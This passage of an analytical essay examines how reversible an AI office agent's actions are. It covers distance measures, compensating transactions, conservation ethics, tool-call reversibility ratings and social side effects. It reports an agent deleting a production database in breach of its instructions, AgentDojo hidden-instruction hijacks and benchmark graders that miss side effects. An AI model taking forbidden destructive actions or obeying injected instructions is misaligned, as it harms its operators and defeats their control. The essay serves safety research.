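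Eckerström Liedholm treats the state of the world as a point in a space with one axis for every variable, and measures the straight-line distance between two points. The measure can include every axis or only a chosen few, and Eckerström Liedholm thinks using all of them is less arbitrary. But a designer still has to choose a unit for each axis. For example, adding an hour of lost work to a changed timestamp requires deciding how many changed timestamps count as much as an hour of lost work.

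A poorly chosen distance measure can also ignore information that the designer included in the states. If the model records what the client has read but the distance compares only folders and mailboxes, sending the folder to the client looks as reversible as archiving it.

### Diminishing returns to recovery

The undiscounted score rises with every bit of residue the agent removes, however much work that takes. In a talk based on the report, *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm gives the example of spilling flour on the floor. Cleaning up most of it is easy, but finding every particle is virtually impossible. A complete reversal would therefore take enormous effort and have a close to zero chance of success, even though most people would call the spill fairly reversible.

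Eckerström Liedholm instead defines reversibility as the fraction of an action's effect that people should reverse if the action turns out badly. In slightly simplified notation, it is the $r$ that maximizes

$$r\,V - C_r\,E_B ,$$

where $V$ is the value of a full reversal, $C_r$ the cost of reversing a fraction $r$, and $E_B$ the good that each unit of cost would do in its next best use. In the report's example, people dam a river to create wetland and come to regret it. Once they remove the dam, 95% of the flooded area drains. Draining the last ponds would require heavy machinery to dig canals, and if that isn't worth the money, the dam was 95% reversible.

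Suppose fully restoring the folder is worth 100 and the backup is readable. The last two columns show the value of stopping at each stage.

| Stage of recovery | Fraction reversed | Total cost | Net value if $E_B = 1$ | Net value if $E_B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup | 0.88 | 5 | 83 | 78 |
| Also rewrite the main edits from memory | 0.96 | 10 | 86 | 76 |
| Also piece together the exact wording | 0.98 | 20 | 78 | 58 |

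By this definition, the overwrite is 96% reversible if the staff have little better to do, and 88% reversible if their time is worth twice as much elsewhere. This is useful for deciding when to stop the recovery work, but it is odd for reversibility to change when the folder hasn't. Similarly, deleting a lunch menu that anyone could retype in five minutes is 0% reversible if nobody cares enough to retype it.

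The formula also assumes that each percent of recovery is worth as much as the one before. That is about right for flour and ponds, but not for a password with one character missing or a program that won't start without its last file. In those cases most of the value comes back at the end, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a 95% complete recovery has restored 95% of the value.

### Restoration and compensation

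Eckerström Liedholm raises a more basic doubt about aiming for the earlier state. Another state may be better, one in which people have cancelled the harm without putting things back as they were, and always preferring the original looks rather like status quo bias. Restoration means going back to the earlier state, in as much detail as the model records, while compensation means making up for the loss in some other way. Database engineers explain the difference most clearly.

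A database groups operations into transactions, each of which either succeeds as a whole or has no effect. The system can roll back a transaction completely while it is in progress, but once the transaction commits, the system discards the information needed to undo it. Transactions work well for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but an order that takes a week would lock other users out of the same records throughout. Gray (1981) listed transactions lasting days or months among the problems that needed further study.

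In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction made of short ones, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, that commit separately. The designer pairs each step $T_i$ with a compensating transaction $C_i$. If $T_3$ fails, the system runs $C_2$ and then $C_1$.

A survey by Colombo and Pace, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, illustrates the method with an online bookshop. The shop takes the books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If no courier is available, it refunds the customer and unpacks the books, then puts them back in stock and emails the customer. The email is part of the compensation even though it reverses nothing. If a compensating step itself fails, the system calls a human operator.

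Unlike a rollback, compensation leaves evidence behind. A bank that sends money back may charge a fee, and even if it doesn't, the account's history shows two transfers instead of none. Keeping the original transfer in the history is an advantage when others have already acted on it. Suppose an empty account receives 100 euros by mistake and its owner passes 90 of them on. Rolling back only the first transfer would leave a payment of 90 euros from an account that never had the money, so the bank has to correct the error with new transactions. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz treat compensation as a range, from traditional undo to transactions written specially for one application.

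Similarity-based reachability can't capture most of that range. If the assistant loses a colleague's rewritten chapter and the company moves the deadline back by a week, the colleague may feel that this makes up for the loss. But START had the old deadline, so the extension either increases the distance from START or leaves it unchanged. A value-based measure has the opposite problem, because it can treat a compensated loss as no loss. An assistant using such a measure could overwrite other people's files whenever it could compensate the owners.

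A designer can avoid both errors by recording the residue and the compensation separately. The states and the distance determine the residue. The person who suffered the loss should judge whether the compensation is enough, unless both sides agreed on terms in advance, as with a shop's refund policy. For some losses, no compensation would be enough.

### What can still be done

Art conservators also work with changes they can't take back. In its 1960s code of ethics, the American Institute for Conservation told them to avoid techniques whose results nobody could undo. Appelbaum (1987) pointed out in *Criteria for Treatment* that common treatments fail this test. A conservator who injects warm gelatin under loose flakes of paint can't reach the gelatin once the paint lies flat. In an experiment by C. V. Horie that Appelbaum cites, earthenware impregnated with an acrylic resin still held about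 half of the resin after eight hours of washing in acetone.

Removal can also do harm. Taking out the stitches that hold an old textile to its mount can turn some of the original fibres to powder, and Appelbaum notes that a job that is troublesome for the conservator is almost always hard on the object. A measure of reversal effort that counted only the conservator's hours would leave out this damage.

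Appelbaum therefore proposed calling a treatment reversible if undoing it leaves a conservator with as wide a range of possible treatments as before. The object doesn't have to return to exactly its earlier state, so a trace of resin is acceptable if it doesn't interfere with later treatment. Where a treatment can't meet this standard, Appelbaum suggested assessing "re-treatability", meaning whether a later conservator could repeat the treatment or use a different material with the first still in place. Written records help because the later conservator can use them to check what is already in the object. An AI office assistant can similarly log which files it changed and when.

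According to LibreTexts' *Principles Governing Conservation Practice*, conservators still find the idea of reversibility attractive, but few believe they can put it into practice. Barclay's *Conservation, Restoration, and repair* reports that conservators increasingly say "removable" and "retreatable", partly because these words allow for degrees.

Re-treatability can rank recoveries differently from distance. For example, a set of page images showing every file a minute before the overwrite is closer to START in wording than the nightly backup, because the images include the last day's edits. But if the client asks for a change next week, the team can make it only in the files restored from the backup. Among the formal measures, attainable utility comes closest to re-treatability when its auxiliary goals are the repairs people may later need.

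Someone would have to list those repairs, which conservators can do because they know roughly what goes wrong with paintings. The test also doesn't measure what is already gone. If a careless restorer scrapes the face off a portrait, the portrait is still re-treatable, because later conservators can clean, line and varnish the canvas as easily as before. The missing face would show up only in a measure of residue.

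## Reversibility ratings for the tool calls of language-model agents

The measures described so far need a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and nobody has either for the computers an AI office assistant works on. A language-model agent acts on those computers by calling tools, which are functions with a name, a description and arguments, such as "delete file" with a path. A designer can't describe every state of a mail server, but can list the agent's tools and read their documentation. Several recent proposals therefore rate how reversible each tool call is and leave the states mostly undescribed.

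The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (repeating the call changes nothing further) or open-world (the tool deals with outside systems). These annotations are only hints, and under the protocol agents should trust them only if they come from a trusted source. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that many suppliers provide annotations but that these are too coarse to show what a call does. The annotations also don't show how to undo a call, and a deletion counts as destructive whether or not a backup exists.

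Simple ratings can also group very different actions together. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* has two levels of reversibility and rates both overwriting data and sending communications as irreversible. On that scale, overwriting a folder is irreversible even if a nightly backup could restore it.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. Roughly 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call if the calls were independent. Real calls aren't independent, because some jobs consist of sending emails and others involve none.

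The 0.8% is also hard to interpret as a level of risk. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, tasks with many repeated file edits are overrepresented. Claude couldn't tell real actions from tests. It also judged calls one at a time, which can miss calls that are only irreversible together, such as deleting both the laptop copy and the server copy of a price list.

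### What the backups restored

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked.

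TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data, so a single call deleted both. PocketOS started rebuilding what it could by hand. Railway, its provider, then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery, separate from the backups that customers set up.

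How reversible the deletion was depended on the interface. Abdelwahab explains for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from the dashboard, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once. Less than two weeks earlier, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The PocketOS recovery suggests that such deletions were permanent for customers but not always for Railway. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so any earlier rating of that call is out of date.

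A Swedish case had a worse outcome. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of the competition show The Challenge, weeks before its release. The backup had failed, so the makers had to recut the whole season from the surviving raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4, which commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. The deletion resembles the one case in ten in which the folder's backup is unreadable, except that people could remake what they had lost.

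### Five classes of tool call

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale of five "Reversibility Classes" and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Name | Test | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
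| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without authorisation |

A call must meet three conditions to qualify for R1. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might meet only the first condition.

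A program looks up each call in a registry, where every tool has a class based on its broadest effect. Rules can lower the class for narrowly defined arguments. For example, a file-editing tool has no effect if the agent asks only for a preview. The rules must match calls known to be harmless, because a check for dangerous words would miss too much. Even a database query that begins with "SELECT", the usual command for reading, can call a function that changes data. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class.

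The program rates an unknown tool R4 unless the tool has MCP annotations from a trusted source. In that case, it rates read-only tools R0, other open-world tools R4, and the rest R3 if they are destructive or R1 if they are not. Defaulting to R4 is safe but could be tiresome, since an assistant with many home-made tools would need permission to use almost any of them until someone had rated them.

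A company can also lower a call's class by having the agent save a copy first. If the assistant copies the folder before overwriting it and can write the copy back, the overwrite can move to R1. The agent must confirm the copy before making the call, or the original class applies. The rating program doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

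### Testing the ratings

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. It puts 333 of them in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools with any effect are in R4, the irreversible class. This share can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.8%, because agents call some tools far more often than others.

Waghmare and Sufi found usable MCP annotations for 481 of the tools. The class derived from the annotations differed from the registry's for 118 of these, and for 61 of those 118 the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask permission. Ten tools that the registry rates R4 were annotated as read-only. Annotations can't express R2 because they have no way to record compensation.

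Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, holding back two for lack of evidence.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |
| All | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The ratings mostly agree at the two ends of the scale and mostly disagree in between, where a reversibility scale is most needed. Only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry kept that label. The overall match of 51% understates agreement across the registry because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. With the registry's mix of classes, the match would be about 74%, mostly because of read-only tools.

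The match rate doesn't show that independent people agree, because AI helped draft the registry and Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong, because it put a browser search tool in R0 although the tool can write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi say the rate neither measures accuracy nor shows that the classes are invalid.

They also went through 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked which actions the agent would have had to stop and ask about. The runs came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, in which hidden instructions try to hijack the agent. An attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could link the success to a particular action.

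| Rule for asking permission | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

With session tracking, once the agent has read any data, every call that could send data out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, since the requested address can contain the data. All 11 extra catches depend on counting web page fetches this way, and without it the score drops back to 18. The gain therefore comes from watching for leaks and provides little support for using five classes instead of two.

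The number of requests also matters. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People may tire of being asked so often. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Still, people may stop reading the requests if a threshold stops the agent in most tasks. The replay can't be used to test this, because it doesn't include what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

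### Restoring a file over a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an agent's edit is safe when someone else has since worked on the same file. They tried three ways of undoing the edit on four small text files, and each way gave the same result on all four.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
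|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | No change, left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | No change, left for a person | No change, left for a person |

Restoring the saved copy recovers the starting state exactly but erases the colleague's work. A measure that counts only the return to the starting state would give this a perfect score. If the baseline is inaction, the target state includes the colleague's paragraph, and the merge is the only one of the three methods that reaches it.

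A database test shows that changing the baseline isn't always enough. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the harness undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the row. The inaction baseline doesn't protect the row either, because without the agent there would have been no table. Someone has to decide that later work deserves protection even when it depends on the agent's mistake.

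Similar problems appeared in Git, the version-control system that programmers use to record changes as "commits". The registry had rated committing as restorable, but if a colleague had made a later commit, the standard command for undoing the agent's commit removed the colleague's from the branch instead. In browsers, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

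These tests disprove some general claims about undo commands, but they don't show how often recovery fails. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases deliberately, and people changed the files one at a time, never while the recovery was running. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the ratings reduce harm in practice.

### Searching for an inverse action

A month earlier, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) described a program that gives each proposed call a score instead of a class. The program looks for a sequence of other calls that would undo the proposed one, and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough sequence. The search relies on facts that a human curator writes about each tool, sorted into five tiers.

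| Tier | What the curator declares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes this one | $w$ |
| T2 | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for this one, at a loss | $w\,(1-w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| T4 | The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches the outside world | 0 |

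The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the curator's confidence in the entry. The loss weight $w_{\text{loss}}$ is 0 or more but less than 1, and stands for whatever compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. With $w = 0.95$ and $w_{\text{loss}} = 0.1$, the score is about 0.86. A sequence scores as much as its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The program blocks any call whose best undo sequence scores below 0.80. It checks conditions against the current records but doesn't simulate the call or test the undo sequence, so a high score is a documented guess that recovery would work.

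Kang and colleagues tested the program on six models working as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company in τ²-bench. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each setting, with and without the program. The program raised the average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. For the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In the shop, those two lost 0.24 and 0.21. The program often blocked returns and exchanges that the shop's customers had legitimately requested, because these actions have effects outside the system.

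Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one of the weaker airline agents, Kang and colleagues removed every tier except T1. The airline has no T1 tools, since rebooking a cancelled flight produces a new reservation number. This version therefore blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes probably does better when something blocks most of them, for whatever reason.

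Task reward is also an imperfect measure of safety. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the automatic graders of two other agent benchmarks by adding unrequested changes to correct runs. One task required three payment requests, and its grader also passed a run that sent one of them twice. Another grader, when it checked only after submission, passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra form field. The graders reliably caught missing work but not unwanted side effects. Abrich didn't examine τ²-bench.

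### When the user changes the request

In April, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) had approached the problem from the user's side, looking at how much of its work an agent can keep when the user changes the request. For example, a user might ask the agent to organise an indoor dinner, then decide on an outdoor barbecue after the agent has emailed a proposal.

Zhai and colleagues divide the agent's situation into its context, meaning the text it has read and written so far, and the outside world. A program can always roll back the context by cutting off the end, but it may be unable to undo changes to the outside world. The division is useful, but rolling back only the context is risky because an agent that no longer has a record of sending an email may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to prevent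 such repeats.

For the world outside, Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: idempotent (I), reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X). They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of available tools in the first two classes:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of tools in I or R}}{\text{number of tools available}} .$$

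When the user changes the request, the method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new version. It rolls the context back to just before that action, compensates where possible, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this wasted an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting over. A separate instance of DeepSeek's model rated the quality of the results about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

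The evidence for the ratio itself is weaker. Quality did fall when a larger share of the tools was hard to undo:

| Reversibility ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told of the change at the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Told midway, rolls back | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Difference | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

But quality also fell for an agent that learned of the change at the start and so had nothing to undo. The difference between the two rows is a better estimate of how much the late change reduced quality, and it is largest at 0.75, not at 0.25. Once the agent has some tools whose effects it can't fully undo, adding more doesn't seem to reduce quality steadily.

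Part of the problem is probably that the ratio counts tools. If the office assistant can only archive, overwrite and send, and only archiving is fully reversible, its ratio is 1/3. Adding seven tools for reading files would raise the ratio to 0.8, but a folder the assistant had sent would be no easier to recall. A ratio based on the calls the agent is likely to make would be more informative, but nobody would know it in advance.

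### The folder under three schemes

Applied to the folder, the schemes agree on archiving and disagree on both of the other actions.

| Action | Reversibility Classes | POLAR | Revisable by Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | R1 | T1, score 1 | Reversible |
| Overwrite | R2 if the team accepts the backup, R4 if it must have the last day's edits | T3, score depends on the weights | Compensable if the backup is acceptable, otherwise irreversible |
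| Send | R4 | T5, score 0 | Compensable |

The sharpest disagreement is over sending messages. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. This makes sense for a proposal that gives the wrong venue, since the recipient only needs the right information, but not for confidential files, since a correction doesn't remove what the recipient has learned. Whether a sent email is compensable therefore depends on its contents, which a rating for the tool alone can't take into account.

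In the overwrite case, POLAR has no entry for the chance that the backup is unreadable. Suppose the curator sets $w$ to 0.9 to account for it. An earlier calculation scored the recovered folder at about 0.82 for closeness to the original, which means a loss weight of 0.18. The score is then $0.9 \times 0.82 \approx 0.74$, the same as the undiscounted similarity-based reachability, and the program blocks the call. With a loss weight of 0.10, the score would be 0.81 and the call would go ahead. Nothing in the program helps the curator choose between the two loss weights.

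### What a class leaves out

A class doesn't distinguish between the actions within it. In the two-week example, overwriting the folder early was right if restoring the files cost 2 and wrong if it cost 6.5, but both would normally count as R2. The suggested policy for R2 requires an approved budget, so someone still has to estimate a numerical cost, much as in budget-bounded reversal.

Reversibility classes also can't be summed across actions. A hundred orders that each cost 12 to undo are a hundred R2 actions, and the label stays the same as the total cost grows. POLAR's score is a number but has the same weakness, because a sequence of a hundred compensable steps scores no lower than its lowest-scoring step.

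In practice, POLAR's score also behaves much like a set of classes. Among 979 calls that it approved, Kang and colleagues found only four different scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would have changed none of these decisions, while raising it to 0.82 would have blocked 105 of the calls. The two decimal places make the score look more precise than the judgements behind it. The score also combines how much can be recovered with how sure the curator is of the recovery, so 0.9 could mean that nine-tenths of the value is certain to be recovered or that the curator is only fairly sure of a full recovery.

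One advantage of classes over the formal measures is that a designer can add a concern the calculation would miss. Waghmare and Sufi put every change to access rights in R3, even if one command would reverse it. An assistant would therefore have to ask before locking its colleagues out of the folder, an action that attainable utility wouldn't penalise. The drawback is that R3 then contains some actions that are easy to undo. A designer who wanted to keep reversibility separate from concerns about access could record access changes with their own flag.

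### Why raters disagree

Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences between the registry and the review partly to three assumptions that the raters hadn't fixed beforehand.

A reversibility rating depends partly on who does the recovering. The review moved ten of the 31 "restorable" tools to R3, the class for recovery that needs a human or an outside process. In the Railway case, a customer using the API would have called the deletion irreversible, while an engineer with access to the off-site copies might have called it hard to recover. Both ratings could be correct because the two people had different means of recovery.

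Raters also differ in how they account for who may have seen a change. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, but if a change merely triggers a notification, only the change itself counts. Moving a meeting is therefore restorable even if forty guests get an email about it. A rater who includes the email will choose a higher class, which is reasonable if some guests have already rebooked their trains.

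The third assumption is about which failures to count. The classes describe a call that works as requested, so a malfunction of the tool itself doesn't count. It is less clear how to treat the risk that a backup is unreadable. A rater who assumes the backup will work can rate the overwrite R2, while one who plans for the bad case will rate it R4. A probability of recovery, such as 0.9, would describe the situation better than either class.

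Waghmare and Sufi recommend that independent raters work from the same evidence and an agreed list of effects, without seeing each other's answers. This should remove much of the disagreement and would show how much of the rest comes from the classes themselves. Some disagreement would remain even with perfect information about the tools. For example, whether the overwritten folder is in R2 depends on whether the team would accept a version without the last day's edits, and the colleague who made those edits may not agree with the others.

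## Irreversible changes in what people know, expect and depend on

What the client learns from the folder is part of the social state, which is what people know, believe, expect, owe one another and depend on. A designer has to decide how much of the social state to include in the model, and the two simplest answers both fail.

If the model leaves out what people remember, deleting the message counts as a full reversal, as it did in the earlier calculations. An assistant that relied on this model could send any message to anyone and treat the action as reversed once it had deleted the message.

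If the model includes everything people remember, no action that anyone observes is reversible. Suppose the assistant archives the folder on Monday and restores it on Wednesday, but a colleague looks for it on Tuesday and finds it missing. The colleague will remember this, so the assistant can't get back to START, where nobody had missed the folder. In such a model, the record of what people have seen only grows, so the graph of states has no loops and the reachability of every earlier state is 0.

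Relative reachability doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Suppose the model has one yes-or-no entry for each thing a person might learn, people never forget, and everything else is reversible. When someone learns one of these things, half of all states become unreachable, so the undiscounted score is 1/2. The score is the same whether a client reads confidential prices or a colleague notices a gap on the drive. Using inaction as the baseline excludes memories people would have formed anyway, but it still counts these two because the assistant caused both.

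### Counting only what matters to someone

The obvious solution is to count a difference only if it matters to someone. The colleague's memory of a missing folder probably changes nothing, while the client's knowledge of the company's prices will affect their next negotiation. A designer could include this in the distance used to score partial recovery. With a distance of 0.01 for the colleague's memory and 2 for the client's knowledge, the undiscounted scores are $e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$ for archiving and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ for sending. This ranking is sensible, but it comes entirely from the distances the designer chose.

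To choose those distances, the designer has to decide whose interests count. If the files show that the company has been overcharging the client, disclosing them harms the company but helps the client, who would object to any attempt to reverse the disclosure. The designer also has to decide whether a change can matter to someone who never finds out about it. If a stranger reads a colleague's medical note in the folder, most people would say the colleague has lost something, even if the stranger never mentions it. A measure based on complaints or later behaviour would miss that loss. Some information matters to nobody until circumstances change, such as a price list that is harmless until a competitor buys the client's firm.

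Even with all this settled, the assistant would have to estimate what people know and expect. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith argue in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023) that unwanted changes to beliefs may be harder to avoid than physical damage because beliefs are largely unobservable. These are serious difficulties, but a designer who refuses to make the value judgements is left with the two models that rank sending no worse than archiving.

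### Recovery that adds a new event

If only differences that matter count, people can recover from some social changes. They usually issue a retraction, apologise or pay for the damage rather than restore the earlier state, and each of these remedies is a new event with its own effects.

For disclosed information, full recovery would mean that the client no longer knew the contents. Nobody can arrange that, but the company can sometimes make the knowledge useless. If the only sensitive item in the folder was a password, the company can change it in a minute, and the client then remembers only the old one. Klassen and colleagues point out that a person's knowledge can change while their beliefs stay the same, because a change in the world can make a belief false. The company can't do this with a diagnosis or a trade secret. It can ask the client to delete the files and keep quiet, but the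 client then learns from the request that the files are sensitive, and may open the message for that reason if they hadn't already.

A correction can replace a false belief with a true one, but to reverse the full effect of a false statement, it would have to reach everyone who heard the statement, even second-hand, and they would have to believe it and drop whatever they had concluded in the meantime. Klassen and colleagues describe several ways an AI system can create false beliefs. It can say something untrue, do something that observers misinterpret, or change the world without telling anyone. Undoing an action without telling anyone can therefore mislead people too. If the assistant tells the team that it has archived the folder and later restores it without a word, the drive is back as it was, but everyone who read the notice is now wrong about where the files are.

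Trust is an expectation based on someone's record, and nobody can remove an entry from that record. Suppose the client judges the company by Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts. After 50 deliveries without a leak, the client puts the chance of a leak on the next one at 1/52, or about 1.9%. One leak raises this to 2/53, or about 3.8%, and the company then needs 51 clean deliveries to bring it back to 1/52. Under this rule, trust recovers fully but slowly, and recovery takes longer if the clean record before the leak was longer.

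Real clients may forgive sooner or never. An apology may suggest to them that the company takes the leak seriously, but it also confirms that the company was at fault and alerts any client who hadn't noticed the leak.

A promise can be easier to undo than a loss of trust, but only the party who received it can undo it. If the assistant promises the client delivery by Friday, the client can release the company, which then owes only what it owed before. The client may want a discount in return. If the company withdraws without the client's agreement, it breaks the promise, which is worse than never having made one.

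People also act on what they expect, so a mistake can become more expensive each day it goes uncorrected. Suppose the assistant gives 40 guests the wrong date for a meeting, and each day five of them buy a non-refundable train ticket for 60 euros. The assistant can correct the date in one step at any time. The guests lose nothing if it does so at once, but they lose 600 euros if it waits two days and 2,400 euros if it waits eight. Full recovery would put them where they would have been if they had never relied on the date. After the correction, the guests will rely on the second date and book for it, so another change would be worse than the first.

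### Rewarding an agent for what others can still do

A penalty based on the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility, misses most of these changes, because the assistant can still do as much as before. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, base the agent's reward on other people's prospects instead. In their setting, the agent finishes its task and leaves, and others then pursue goals of their own. The agent doesn't know exactly what they want, so it has a set of possible value functions $V$, each giving the return someone could expect from a state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. When it reaches a final state $s'$, its reward is

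$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s').$$

Before that, it receives only the first term, which is its ordinary task reward $r_1$ multiplied by $\alpha_1$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. Alamdari and colleagues offer three versions of $F$:

- the expected return, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$;
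- the worst case, which is the lowest $V(s')$ among the value functions with positive probability;
- losses only, $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state.

The choice can decide whether the assistant sends the folder. Suppose a coming negotiation is worth 10 to the company and 2 to the client, and sending the folder would change these values to 4 and 8. With equal weight on both parties, $F$ has these values:

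| Version of $F$ | Folder not sent | Folder sent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6 | 6 |
| Worst case | 2 | 4 |
| Losses only | 6 | 3 |

Using the expected return makes the assistant indifferent to the disclosure. Using the worst case gives it a reason to send the files, because the client was the worse-off party. Only the losses-only version discourages sending them, even if the client had a right to see them.

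Another version rewards the agent according to the chance that the next person can begin their task at all. Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a building where five others might later need the key to a mail room. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it chose a room open to four of them, and with $\alpha_2 = 25$, it carried the key to a distant common area open to all five. Unlike attainable utility, this reward would give an assistant a reason not to lock its colleagues out of the folder.

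The main comparison took place in a simulated kitchen. One agent received no auxiliary reward. Another used a method based on Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks, in which the agent imagines doing the next person's task itself. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the extra steps the agent took and the second is the extra steps the next person needed.

| Scenario | No auxiliary reward | Agent imagines itself next | Agent considers the next person |
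|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge ruins the food | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next person has a peanut allergy | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next person can't easily reach the top shelf | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next person needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The difference is clearest in the peanut row. Cleaning the kitchen takes one step and is enough for the agent, but the next person needs it disinfected, which takes two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method because this version had no baseline to discourage interference. The agent also knew for certain what the next person wanted, which an office assistant rarely does.

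More caring was not always better. In a second environment, two agents used a shared key, one after the other, to build boxes. With a low $\alpha_2$, the first agent put the key back and lost little reward by doing so. With a high $\alpha_2$, it carried materials for the second agent and lost so much reward that the two agents' average reward fell.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) also defines negative side effects by what other agents can still do. Its definition is for programs that plan from an explicit model of their actions.

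### Epistemic side effects

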